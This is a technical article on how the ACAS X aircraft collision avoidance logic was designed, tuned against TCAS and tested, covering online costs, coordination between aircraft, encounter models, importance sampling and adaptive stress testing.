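Some requirements depend on information that the table's states leave out, such as height above the ground or how long an advisory has been active. Adding each as a state variable would multiply the size of the table. ACAS X instead adds online costs to the averaged table costs just before it chooses. Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, lists those in a development version in which an NMAC cost 0.65:

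| Situation | Online cost |
|---|---|
| Any advisory below about 1,000 feet | Infinite |
| "Descend" below about 1,100 feet | Infinite |
| "Increase descent" below about 1,550 feet | Infinite |
| Reversing or ending an advisory within 10 seconds of issuing it | 0.05 |
| Any other change within 10 seconds | 0.025 |
| New advisory within 10 seconds of ending the last | 0.05 |
| Any advisory in the first 3 seconds of tracking an intruder | Infinite |

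An infinite cost bans an advisory. Each altitude limit is a pair of limits 200 feet apart, so that an advisory does not repeatedly become available and unavailable when an aircraft flies near the boundary. For example, a descending aircraft can receive "descend" until it passes 1,000 feet, but an aircraft climbing from below must reach 1,200 feet before it can receive that advisory. The three-second ban gives the tracking filters time to settle.

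### Coordinating with another equipped aircraft

The obvious way to coordinate two equipped aircraft is to compute a joint table that gives the best pair of advisories for every state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried this, along with simpler methods, in 500,000 encounters for each:

| Method | NMACs per million, perfect sensors | NMACs per million, noisy sensors | First aircraft alerts, noisy sensors |
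|---|---|---|---|
| Joint table, each aircraft decides separately | 7.7 | 165 | 30% |
| Joint table, one aircraft decides for both | – | 15.1 | 31% |
| Ordinary table, no coordination | 7.0 | 30.4 | 41% |
| Ordinary table, incompatible advisories banned | 2.7 | 6.8 | 41% |
| TCAS | 12.0 | 13.7 | 51% |

The joint table worked well when both aircraft had the same information. With noisy sensors, it led to 12 times as many NMACs as TCAS. Each aircraft's advisory depended on the other aircraft carrying out its half of a plan, but the two sometimes calculated different plans. In one encounter, both received "descend" advisories and passed 15 feet apart vertically. The ordinary table assumes that the intruder will not help, so it alerts earlier and leaves more time to correct a mistake.

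ACAS X bans incompatible advisories. It uses the same messages as TCAS, so an aircraft can coordinate with another without identifying whether the other carries TCAS or ACAS X. The aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority. If it selects a climb, it sends "do not climb", and the other aircraft gives every climbing advisory an infinite online cost.

This basic version was not good enough in Asmar's later simulations, where its risk ratio was 0.0066, compared with 0.0025 for TCAS. Asmar added further online costs. If the following aircraft alerts first, the leader now has to choose a compatible direction. Other penalties discourage either aircraft from changing its advisory before the other pilot has had time to respond. With these additions, the results were:

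| Leading aircraft | Following aircraft | Risk ratio | Induced risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | TCAS | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| ACAS X | TCAS | 0.0026 | 0.0015 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| ACAS X | ACAS X | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |

The induced risk ratio counts only the NMACs that the collision avoidance system causes. ACAS X prevented enough other NMACs to match or lower the total for two TCAS aircraft, but every pairing that included it induced at least about twice as many as the TCAS pair. Asmar suggests that this may need further investigation. ACAS X had a clearer operational advantage, alerting in 17% of encounters in the mixed pairs while the TCAS aircraft alerted in 47%.

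Asmar also simulated crews who ignored their advisories. When the leading aircraft did not respond, the risk ratio was 0.027 with ACAS X on both aircraft and 0.058 with TCAS on both. When the following aircraft did not respond, the risk ratios were 0.022 and 0.040. ACAS X therefore left about half as much risk as TCAS in the kind of situation that led to the Überlingen collision.

### Several intruders

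Encounters with more than one intruder are rare. Asmar cites a search of nine months of radar data that found 3,803 such encounters, 95% of them involving three aircraft. Including each extra intruder in the table would add at least two variables and make the table at least a hundred times larger, so ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them.

Asmar gives an example with invented costs:

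| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Worst case | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours "climb", which is excellent against one intruder but poor against the other. ACAS X instead chooses the action whose worst case is least bad, which is "descend". One reason not to add the costs is that the sum counts the cost of a single alert once for each intruder, which makes the system wait longer when it may need to act sooner.

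The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores every risk except the largest. If the costs in the example were all collision risk, climbing would be safer overall. Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory proposed adding only the collision costs and counting the cost of the alert once. This would avoid both problems, but the table would have to store the two kinds of cost separately. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plotted the resulting policy but published simulation results only for the sum and the worst case. With noisy sensors and two unequipped intruders, logic with no reward for withholding alerts led to 1.4 NMACs per 1,000 encounters under the worst-case rule and 1.7 under the sum, compared with 3.0 for TCAS.

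Neither rule can alert until at least one intruder would justify an alert on its own. If "no alert" has the lowest cost against each intruder, it also has the lowest total cost and the lowest worst-case cost. But an aircraft may need extra time to get above or below a whole group.

Sometimes the best course is to fly level between two intruders, but the table has no advisory for this. Asmar added a "level off" advisory that limits vertical speed to 250 feet per minute up or down. Under written rules, the system considers this advisory when avoiding different intruders requires moving in opposite directions, or when two leading aircraft send conflicting messages. The rules ban it if an unequipped intruder is close in altitude and not moving away fast enough. With two ACAS X aircraft and one unequipped intruder, the induced risk ratio was still higher than for TCAS (0.015 compared with 0.013).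 Many of the induced NMACs happened when an aircraft avoiding the other equipped one moved towards the unequipped one.

### How far the advice is still optimal

The dynamic programming calculation finds the best policy for a single unequipped intruder, a known state and no online costs. Anything added in flight changes how the system chooses an advisory but not the stored costs, which were calculated as if the system could follow the original policy from the next second onwards.

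For example, an aircraft at 1,500 feet may receive "descend". The stored cost of this advisory allows for a later "increase descent" if the first descent proves too slow. At 1,500 feet per minute, however, the aircraft reaches 1,450 feet after two seconds, and the online costs then rule out "increase descent". The stored cost therefore understates the risk of "descend". Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos list the ability to account for future limits among the strengths of dynamic programming, but it can account only for limits that are in the model.

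The penalties for changing an advisory create a similar mismatch. In Asmar's version, a reversal carried a penalty of 0.008 in the table and a further 0.05 in flight during the first 10 seconds. The table therefore undervalues waiting until the right direction is clear, because its values leave out the extra penalty for reversing a wrong first choice.

These mismatches may matter little in practice. Asmar tested one of them by building most of the coordination rules into the table, which increased the number of states from 15.1 million to 75.5 million. The risk ratio fell only from 0.00185 to 0.00183. Asmar concluded that the online method was suboptimal in general but good enough for ACAS X. The test covered only coordination, and the larger table was still an approximation.

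The additions also bring back some of the hand-written logic that the table was meant to replace. Asmar rejected TCAS's method of reconciling advisories against several intruders because it would probably need rules specific to particular advisories, which developers would have to rewrite whenever the set of advisories changed. The "level off" advisory then needed its own advisory-specific rules.

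## Adjusting the costs until pilots and controllers could accept the alerts

The table gives the cheapest advisory for whatever costs the developers enter, and their first choices produced advice that pilots were unlikely to trust. Holland and colleagues describe how Lincoln Laboratory revised the logic nine times in fifteen months to prepare a version for a flight test in August 2013. Each round followed the same steps:

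1. Simulate ACAS X and TCAS in identical encounters and calculate every performance measure.
2. List the areas where ACAS X falls short and rank them by importance.
3. Find the term in the cost function that governs each fault.
4. Change that cost, by hand or with an automated search, or add a new term if none fits.
5. Recompute the table and repeat.

A round took about seven weeks on average. The research versions of the table took only minutes to compute, so most of that time probably went into simulating encounters and deciding what to change.

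The developers used three groups of measures:

| Group | What they measured | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk ratio, with induced and unresolved NMACs counted separately | The system must prevent collisions without causing new ones |
| Operational suitability | Alerts in encounters that were not dangerous, and how far each alert departed from the current vertical rate | Unnecessary manoeuvres disrupt pilots and controllers |
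| Pilot acceptability | Reversals, crossings, and the timing, duration and order of advisories | Pilots may misunderstand or distrust surprising advice |

The safety figures came from millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of American airspace. For the other two groups, the developers mainly replayed the 100,000 encounters that the FAA had recorded around American airports. They also examined hundreds of these encounters one by one. When they found a fault in one, they defined it in general terms so that a computer could look for it in all the others.

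ACAS X had to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, so the developers did not have to set an absolute limit on reversals. But this rule also made TCAS's compromises the minimum standard for ACAS X, and it did not specify how to trade one measure against another once ACAS X was ahead on both.

### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

The first round produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, ACAS X reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

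A fixed cost for each reversal can allow repeated reversals. With the research value of 0.01, a reversal is worthwhile whenever it appears to cut the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point, however many reversals have come before. Ten reversals cost 0.1, a tenth of the cost of an NMAC. The pilot models described earlier also give a pilot the same chance of obeying the tenth instruction as the second, so they don't penalize confusing the crew.

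The developers raised the cost of a reversal and banned any further reversal in the same encounter by giving it an infinite cost. TCAS already had a similar rule, which allows only one reversal in response to the geometry of an encounter. The drawback of the ban is that ACAS X can't reverse again if the intruder changes direction after the first reversal.

The developers also had to decide which reversals were reasonable. In these simulations the own aircraft's pilot always responded in the standard way, so they accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first alert and created a vertical chase. Otherwise, they concluded that ACAS X should have chosen a better first advisory.

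### Crossings and disruptive alerts

The first round also had 54% more crossings than TCAS. The logic later reversed many of these advisories because crossing no longer looked best. Pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below, and a crossing may contradict a controller's clearance. Crossing can still be safest when the aircraft are closing fast vertically and will cross before the pilot can respond to any other advisory. The developers adjusted the logic to favour crossings only in such cases.

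By the last round, ACAS X had 53% fewer crossings than TCAS. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued a crossing, ACAS X did not alert at all. Many of those aircraft were going to pass each other at a safe horizontal distance.

A third fault was that, in the first three rounds, ACAS X issued climb or descend advisories to more pilots than TCAS did, even though it alerted less often overall. Holland and colleagues class these advisories as disruptive because they require a change of altitude. "Level off" is less disruptive, since it often matches what the pilot already intends to do, and an advisory such as "do not descend" may require no action.

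The developers raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates. For an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, "level off" requires a change of 1,500 feet per minute and "climb" requires 3,000. The stronger advisory therefore has to reduce the risk enough to justify the extra cost. Over the next six rounds, level-offs and preventive advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents.

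An encounter in the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues shows the behaviour the developers wanted. Two aircraft were due to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS told one aircraft to descend through the other's altitude, told it to climb two seconds later, and then told it to level off. ACAS X issued only one alert, "do not descend", nine seconds after the first TCAS alert.

### The results against TCAS

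The 2012 article contains an earlier comparison, made after six rounds of simulation:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 | −46% |
| Alerts with 500-foot separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Alerts with 1,000-foot separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Alerts on parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

The changes in the table are calculated from the article's counts. The article's text gives the reduction in risk as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but the second figure appears to be the new risk as a percentage of the old one. The text also gives the increase on parallel approaches as 38% and the fall in total alerts as 40%, although the counts give a fall of about 34%.

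Holland and colleagues report larger gains after the ninth round of their effort, but their figures also disagree in places:

| Measure | Change from TCAS, summary table | Different figure elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | −59% | – |
| Induced NMACs | −50% | – |
| Unresolved NMACs | −66% | – |
| All alerts | −59% | −50% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | – |
| Alerts with 500-foot separation | −67% | – |
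| Alerts with 1,000-foot separation | −71% | −55% |
| Disruptive alerts with 1,000-foot separation | −55% | −76% |
| Reversals | −65% | −68% |
| Crossings | −53% | – |
| Strengthenings | +6% | – |

The risk ratio fell from 3.60% with TCAS to 1.48%. The paper divides the TCAS figure into 1.62% induced and 1.90% unresolved, which add up to only 3.52%. A misprint of 1.98% as 1.90% would explain both this gap and why the paper gives the reduction in unresolved NMACs as 66% when its printed figures imply 65%.

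A 59% reduction in the total number of alerts is more plausible than 50%, because the paper reports reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. If these groups cover all the encounters, the overall figure must lie between 52% and 64%. None of the discrepancies changes the direction of a result. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), a two-page summary, repeats the 59% reduction in collision risk but gives the reduction in unnecessary disruptive alerts as 25%.

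The increase in strengthenings breaks the rule that ACAS X must equal or beat TCAS on every measure, but the developers accepted it because the two systems handle uncertain threats differently. ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that it predicts will be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it later. TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

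The alert figures are probably biased in favour of ACAS X. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the recorded encounters are ones in which TCAS had alerted, so the collection is unlikely to include encounters in which only ACAS X would alert. This also weakens the finding that ACAS X created no new areas of frequent alerts around New York, because the data come from places where TCAS was already alerting.

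The developers also tested the final logic on the same recordings they had used to find its faults. Because there were more than 100,000 encounters and a few dozen settings, this reuse probably affected the results less than the way the encounters were selected.

The two papers also do not show how much tuning improved safety. The risk ratio of TCAS fell from 8.96% in the first comparison to 3.60% in the second, so the test conditions must have changed. ACAS X's larger advantage in 2013 may therefore come partly from different simulations.

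### Two level aircraft, 500 feet apart

Holland and colleagues plot the two systems' advisories for an aircraft flying level and head-on towards a level intruder at 8,000 feet. The plots show where many of the alerts were eliminated.

TCAS begins to alert about 26 seconds before the aircraft pass. If they are between 350 and 600 feet apart vertically, it issues a preventive advisory. If they are closer than 350 feet, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. At this altitude, 600 feet is the altitude threshold for an RA and 350 feet is the target vertical separation.

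ACAS X alerts in a much smaller region than TCAS, and all its advisories start later except the strengthened ones. TCAS always alerts when the aircraft are 500 feet apart, while ACAS X never does. About half of the recorded TCAS alerts in the United States involve aircraft with this separation.

ACAS X still alerted in some encounters with planned separations of 500 or 1,000 feet. The developers suspected that pilots had held their altitude imprecisely, that an aircraft had failed to level off, or that the measurements were noisy. The individual encounters they examined supported these explanations, so some of the remaining alerts were responses to real mistakes.

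### Parallel approaches and ACAS Xo

Parallel approaches were the main exception to the improvement in 2012. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the developers had left them out of the model because they pose little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The model lets both aircraft accelerate sideways at random, whereas pilots on parallel approaches steer towards separate runways. This difference probably made harmless approaches look more dangerous than they were.

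These approaches were already a problem with TCAS. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that these approaches accounted for 92.6% of RAs in the San Francisco area between October 2010 and March 2011, 56.3% around Atlanta and 54.1% around Denver. Pilots often responded by switching TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. This stops the unwanted RAs but also removes RA protection against every other aircraft.

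Making the ordinary ACAS X logic more tolerant of nearby aircraft could weaken its protection elsewhere. The developers therefore gave ACAS Xo a separate table for the aircraft on the neighbouring approach. That aircraft can come closer without triggering an RA, while an unexpected third aircraft triggers one as usual.

When using the separate table, the system must still detect a pilot who strays towards the other runway. Smith calculated the worst case for runways 3,000 feet apart, assuming that the threatened pilot takes five seconds to respond. If the intruder turns 30 degrees off course, the system can have as little as ten seconds to alert. In that time it must distinguish a dangerous mistake from the normal corrections a pilot makes to line up with the runway.

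### Searching for better settings

It is difficult to predict how a change in one setting will affect the others, and testing every combination would take too long. Smith automated the search with a surrogate model, a formula that estimates how well a combination of settings will perform before anyone simulates it. The search worked as follows:

1. Choose eight of the 46 design parameters that seem relevant, and keep the five with the strongest effects on safety and unnecessary alerts.
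2. Simulate 40 widely spread combinations of these five, each on 100,000 pairs of approaches.
3. Fit the surrogate model to the results. It gives a predicted score for every untested combination, and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
4. Simulate the most promising combination, add the result to the data and refit the model.
5. Repeat the last step until 80 more combinations have been tested.

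The search picks the combination with the highest expected improvement. If lower scores are better, y_min is the best score so far, and a new combination has a predicted score of ŷ with a standard deviation of ŝ, then

expected improvement = (y_min − ŷ) Φ(z) + ŝ φ(z), where z = (y_min − ŷ) ÷ ŝ

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 0.0080. A combination with a predicted score of 0.0079 and a standard deviation of 0.0001 has an expected improvement of about 0.0001. Another combination has a worse predicted score, 0.0085, but a larger standard deviation, 0.002. Its expected improvement is about 0.0006, so the search tests it first. This keeps the search from settling too early on small refinements of a mediocre solution.

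To build the test set, Smith paired recorded approach tracks as if the aircraft were flying to runways 3,000 feet apart, and deliberately included many serious deviations. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the 100,000 pairs ended in an NMAC. The results with each system were:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xo |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 7 | 2 |
| Alerts in encounters without an NMAC | 35.8% | 12.9% |
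| Encounters with a strengthening | 1,562 | 596 |
| Encounters with a reversal | 2,283 | 236 |

The reduction in alerts is large, but the difference in safety is based on only five NMACs. Smith also found that the tuned logic outperformed TCAS on sets of encounters that were not used for tuning.

The alert cost was not the most important setting. Smith returned each of the five parameters in turn to its ACAS Xa value and left the other four as tuned:

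| Parameter returned to its ACAS Xa value | NMACs | Unnecessary alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12.9% |
| Alert cost | 2 | 20.5% |
| Seconds of alerting allowed once the aircraft are in horizontal conflict | 10 | 10.7% |
| Horizontal size of the conflict zone | 0 | 51.6% |
| Vertical size of the conflict zone | 2 | 24.1% |
| Range at which the special logic for slow closure begins | 0 | 70.9% |

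The table performed best when it was optimized to treat aircraft as in conflict only within 278 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, a smaller zone than the official 500 and 100 feet. The developers still judged its safety by the official definition.

Researchers have since used the same approach with other types of logic. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) describes using a surrogate model to tune a system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier deep reinforcement learning systems had performed worse than existing solutions, and the tuning improved both safety and operational performance.

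### Who decides what counts as better?

An automated search needs a single score. Smith used

score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × unnecessary alert rate

and chose these weights after trying several pairs and ranking some of the results by hand. In this test set, they make one NMAC equivalent to about 1,300 unnecessary alerts. One of the rejected combinations had one NMAC instead of two, but an unnecessary alert rate of 15.3% instead of 12.9%. With weights of 0.975 and 0.025, it would have scored better than the winner. A small change in the weights was enough to change which of the two was "optimal".

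The full system had many more measures to balance. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, developed a way to infer the weights from people's choices. Experts find it hard to say how much a reversal should count against a crossing, but they can compare the results of two designs and say which they prefer. The method starts with a rough, uncertain estimate of each weight, then uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to the weights that best explain the experts' answers. It can also select the next pair of designs to show them, based on which comparison is expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

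In a small test with two measures, the initial weights were 0.99 for NMACs and 0.01 for RAs. After an expert compared some designs, the weights became 0.508 and 0.492. Each weight gives the importance of meeting a target rate for that measure, and the target for NMACs is far lower, so the similar weights do not mean that the expert considered an RA almost as bad as an NMAC.

Lepird then applied the method to ACAS X, with eight penalties to tune and twelve performance measures. Each design took about 20 minutes to simulate on 512 computing nodes. After searching for several weeks with weights set by intuition, the team showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilot associations. These groups wanted to improve measures 3, 4 and 12, and would accept worse results on measures 1 and 2 in exchange for better results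 on 3 and 4.

The weight for measure 12 rose from 0.05 to 0.232, but the measure's average value in the new designs fell by only 3%. Measures 3 and 4 fell by 6% and 8%, while measures 1 and 2 hardly changed. The search therefore moved in the direction the groups had asked for without the sacrifice they had been willing to make. But five designs allow only ten pairings, which is little information for estimating twelve weights, so the developers' original intuition probably still had a considerable influence.

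Lepird numbered the measures instead of naming them, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". So only people involved in the project could know which measures had become more important.

### What "optimized" means

Dynamic programming optimizes the table for the costs the developers choose, but it does not guarantee that those costs are the best ones. The developers stopped tuning when the results met their goals, and other experts could have settled on different costs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that system experts and operational users define the objectives.

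The process is therefore more like developing TCAS than the word "optimized" suggests. In both cases, engineers make a change, simulate the result and look for side effects. With ACAS X, though, a change to one cost carries through to every state in the table. ACAS X went through nine revisions in fifteen months, which suggests that this is faster than revising TCAS, although the nearly six years for TCAS version 7.1 also included formal validation.

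The developers could not correct every fault by changing the weights. For traffic advisories, Lepird used a genetic algorithm to search for settings at which improving one measure would make another worse. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. The results showed that the logic itself was limiting performance. After the developers changed the logic and tuned it again, the traffic advisories improved on every measure.

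## Testing the logic in simulation and in flight

The tuning depended on the quality of the encounters it used. Recordings alone are not enough, because jet airliners now collide in mid-air only about once in 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues. Kochenderfer and colleagues list four sources of test encounters for ACAS X: replayed radar recordings, statistical models of the airspace, models of particular procedures such as parallel approaches, and deliberately difficult encounters. The developers also flew the system against real aircraft, first in scripted tests and then in ordinary operations.

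### Building encounters from radar data

Many of the earlier simulations used an American encounter model built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers picked out the aircraft that came close to each other and extracted variables such as altitude, speed and vertical rate.

The model cannot draw these variables independently. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example. A Bayesian network captures such relationships in a diagram where arrows lead to each variable from those it depends on, called its parents. Each variable also has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the relevant table entries:

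P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The entries come from counts of recorded encounters. *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) includes part of such a table. The aircraft passed between 1,450 and 1,950 feet apart vertically in 64,764 encounters, and in 15,765 of these they were 2 to 3 nautical miles apart horizontally. Once the model has drawn a vertical distance in that range, it therefore has a 24% probability of drawing a horizontal distance of 2 to 3 nautical miles.

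A second network describes how each aircraft's motion changes from one moment to the next. In both the American model and the European model based on it, the first network sets the positions and speeds at the closest point, and the second fills in the movements before and after it.

Researchers use two kinds of model, depending on whether anyone is managing the conflict:

- **Correlated models** cover aircraft with transponders when at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller may already have told one of them to turn or level off because of the other, so the model generates both paths together.
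- **Uncorrelated models** cover aircraft flying by sight with no one coordinating them. The model generates each path separately and then combines them into an encounter.

Europe needs its own model because its traffic differs. The main source of unwanted RAs there is aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, rather than 500-foot visual separation, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). The older European models were also out of date. Since they were built, flights above 39,000 feet had become common, descent speeds more varied, and more aircraft were flying direct routes instead of fixed ones.

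The new model uses more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Its developers changed the American design in several ways. They removed the effects of recorded RAs, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would start avoiding each other before the system under test acted. They also made aircraft more likely to slow their climb or descent near the standard altitudes that controllers assign.

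Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not coordinate the timing of the two aircraft's movements well, so it may produce fewer level-off alerts than real traffic does. It also covers only two aircraft at a time and excludes encounters where neither aircraft is under air traffic control.

### How many runs a rare event needs

Suppose that each simulated encounter has a probability p of ending in an NMAC. In N independent runs, the expected number of NMACs is Np, and the standard error of the estimated probability, as a fraction of p, is

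√[(1 − p) ÷ Np] ≈ 1 ÷ √(Np)

A standard error of 10% requires Np to be 100, which takes about 100 ÷ p runs, or 10¹¹ runs if p is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). EUROCONTROL needed about three months on cloud computers to simulate 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour. At that rate, 10¹¹ runs would take nearly 180 years.

The first remedy is to simulate only close encounters and account separately for how often they occur. If one close encounter in 5,000 ends in an NMAC, 500,000 runs produce about 100 NMACs, which is enough. EUROCONTROL went further in its safety tests. It took encounters in which aircraft had passed within half a nautical mile horizontally and treated the exact distance as a matter of chance. It then generated new encounters in which the horizontal distance was always less than 500 feet, so only vertical separation could prevent an NMAC.

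These simulations represented about thirty billion flight hours, some 2,500 times as many as the recordings covered. The extra runs reduce sampling error but cannot correct errors in the model. The safety version of the model is based on only 22,876 recorded encounters, and a pattern missing from those may also be missing from the simulations.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by generating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then giving each one less weight. If f(x) is the real probability of encounter x and g(x) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate is

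p ≈ (1 ÷ N) × Σ f(xᵢ) ÷ g(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in an NMAC

For example, suppose 1% of encounters are vertical chases, 1% of those chases end in an NMAC, and no other encounters end in one. The probability of an NMAC is then 0.0001, and ordinary sampling needs about a million runs for a standard error of 10%. If half of the simulated encounters are vertical chases, each chase has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. About 100 NMACs will occur in 20,000 runs, and the estimate is 100 × 0.02 ÷ 20,000, or 0.0001.

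The method can give misleading estimates if the simulation undersamples another source of risk. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the other encounters also ends in an NMAC, which adds about 10% to the total risk. The 10,000 simulated encounters of this kind will usually contain no NMACs, so the estimate will be too low. If one does occur, it has a weight of 1.98 instead of 0.02 and roughly doubles the estimate.

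The difficulty is therefore choosing g. The ideal choice would generate only NMACs, in proportion to their real probabilities, but finding it would require already knowing which encounters end in one. The cross-entropy method approaches it in steps:

1. Generate encounters from the current version of g, starting with the real distribution.
2. Select those in which the aircraft came closest, for example the closest tenth.
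3. Adjust g to make encounters like these more common, weighting each by f ÷ g.
4. Repeat until many of the generated encounters are NMACs, then use the final g for importance sampling.

For a variable divided into ranges, step 3 sets the new probability of each range to its share of the total weight of the selected encounters. If NMACs arise in several ways, however, the method can converge on one and undersample the others, which leads to the same underestimate as in the example.

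### Why TCAS has no single risk ratio

Even with enough runs, the result depends on what the simulation includes. The studies described so far give very different risk ratios for TCAS:

| Study | Conditions | TCAS risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | One aircraft equipped | 0.13 |
| Katz and colleagues | Both equipped, both crews comply | 0.016 |
| Asmar | Both equipped, both crews comply | 0.0025 |
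| Asmar | Both equipped, one crew ignores its RAs | 0.040–0.058 |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | Comparison during tuning, 2012 | 0.090 |
| Holland and colleagues | Comparison during tuning, 2013 | 0.036 |

Some of the variation comes from how many aircraft carry TCAS, whether their crews obey it, and which encounters are tested. If a test set contains only encounters that would end in an NMAC without any system, TCAS cannot induce new ones, and its risk ratio will look better than it should. An older European set of vertical chases had nearly this problem, because all the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically. EUROCONTROL later built a set with vertical separations up to 200 feet, partly to assess induced NMACs.

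A risk ratio for ACAS X from one study therefore cannot be compared with a ratio for TCAS from another. Both systems have to fly the same encounters, with the same pilots and sensors. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce a comparison of this kind from an FAA presentation. The percentages below are calculated from its figures:

| Measure | Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
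|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability | LLCEM (American correlated model) | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
| NMAC probability | SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| NMAC probability | SA01 (vertical chases) | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | TRAMS (TCAS monitoring) | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts at 500-foot separation | TRAMS | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
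| Altitude crossings | TRAMS | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | TRAMS | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

An NMAC with TCAS is almost 190 times as likely in the vertical chases as in the American model's encounters. The comparison between TCAS and ACAS X varies much less across the sets of encounters, and ACAS X is safer in all three.

Using identical encounters also makes the comparison more precise. If every encounter in the American set counts equally, TCAS had about 1,298 NMACs and ACAS X about 1,039, a difference of 259. If each system were tested on a separate set of encounters, the standard error of that difference would be about 48. If both systems were tested on the same set and 900 encounters led to an NMAC with both, those would cancel out, and the standard error would fall to about 23.

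The safety gain on the two general sets is much smaller than the 59% reported after the 2013 tuning. The later figures come from a version close to the one that RTCA accepted, so they better indicate how the finished system performs. They do not show why the gain shrank, because both the logic and the encounters had changed.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Average results show little about how the remaining NMACs happen. Engineers traditionally investigated this with stress tests, in which they took pairs of flight paths recorded before TCAS existed and made them harder than anything in the recordings. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the FAA's technical centre used these tests to find the limits of TCAS, but people can only design tests for problems they think of.

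Adaptive stress testing automates the search. The simulation contains ACAS X, two aircraft and a probabilistic model of how their pilots fly. In each second, the search chooses what the pilots do, such as turning or changing their vertical rate. It scores the resulting encounter as follows:

- It adds the logarithm of the probability of each second's events.
- If the encounter ends in an NMAC, it adds a large bonus.
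- If not, it subtracts the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among encounters that end in an NMAC, the most likely one has the highest score. The distance penalty helps the search find NMACs because a close pass scores higher than a distant one. Without the probability term, the search could have one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment, which would reveal nothing useful about ACAS X.

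There are far too many possible encounters to simulate them all, so Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each second's choice as a branch of a tree. The search simulates an encounter to the end and uses the score to update its estimate of each branch it took. It then tries branches with higher estimates more often, while still exploring those it has rarely tried. Because the FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software, the search could not read or reset the system's internal state. It therefore chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, since replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter.

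The researchers ran the search from 100 starting situations drawn from the American encounter model, and found an NMAC in 18. Both aircraft carried an early version of ACAS Xa, the sensors were perfect, and the pilots always obeyed after a delay of 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 seconds for later ones. The NMACs included three types:

- **Crossing during the pilot's delay.** ACAS X tells one pilot to climb, but the two aircraft cross in altitude before that pilot responds. The pilot then starts climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reverses the advisory too late, and an NMAC follows 36 seconds into the encounter.
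- **Fast turns and descents.** One aircraft turns at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descends rapidly. The turn shortens the time available, and ACAS X does not attempt a reversal.
- **Manoeuvring against the advisory.** During the response delay, a pilot flies in the opposite direction to the advisory before finally obeying it.

The search was designed to cause NMACs, so the 18% does not measure how often the logic fails in ordinary encounters. In the comparison above, ordinary simulation of a later version produced about one NMAC in 5,700 encounters. The other 82 searches may have missed failures, so they do not prove that those starting situations were safe.

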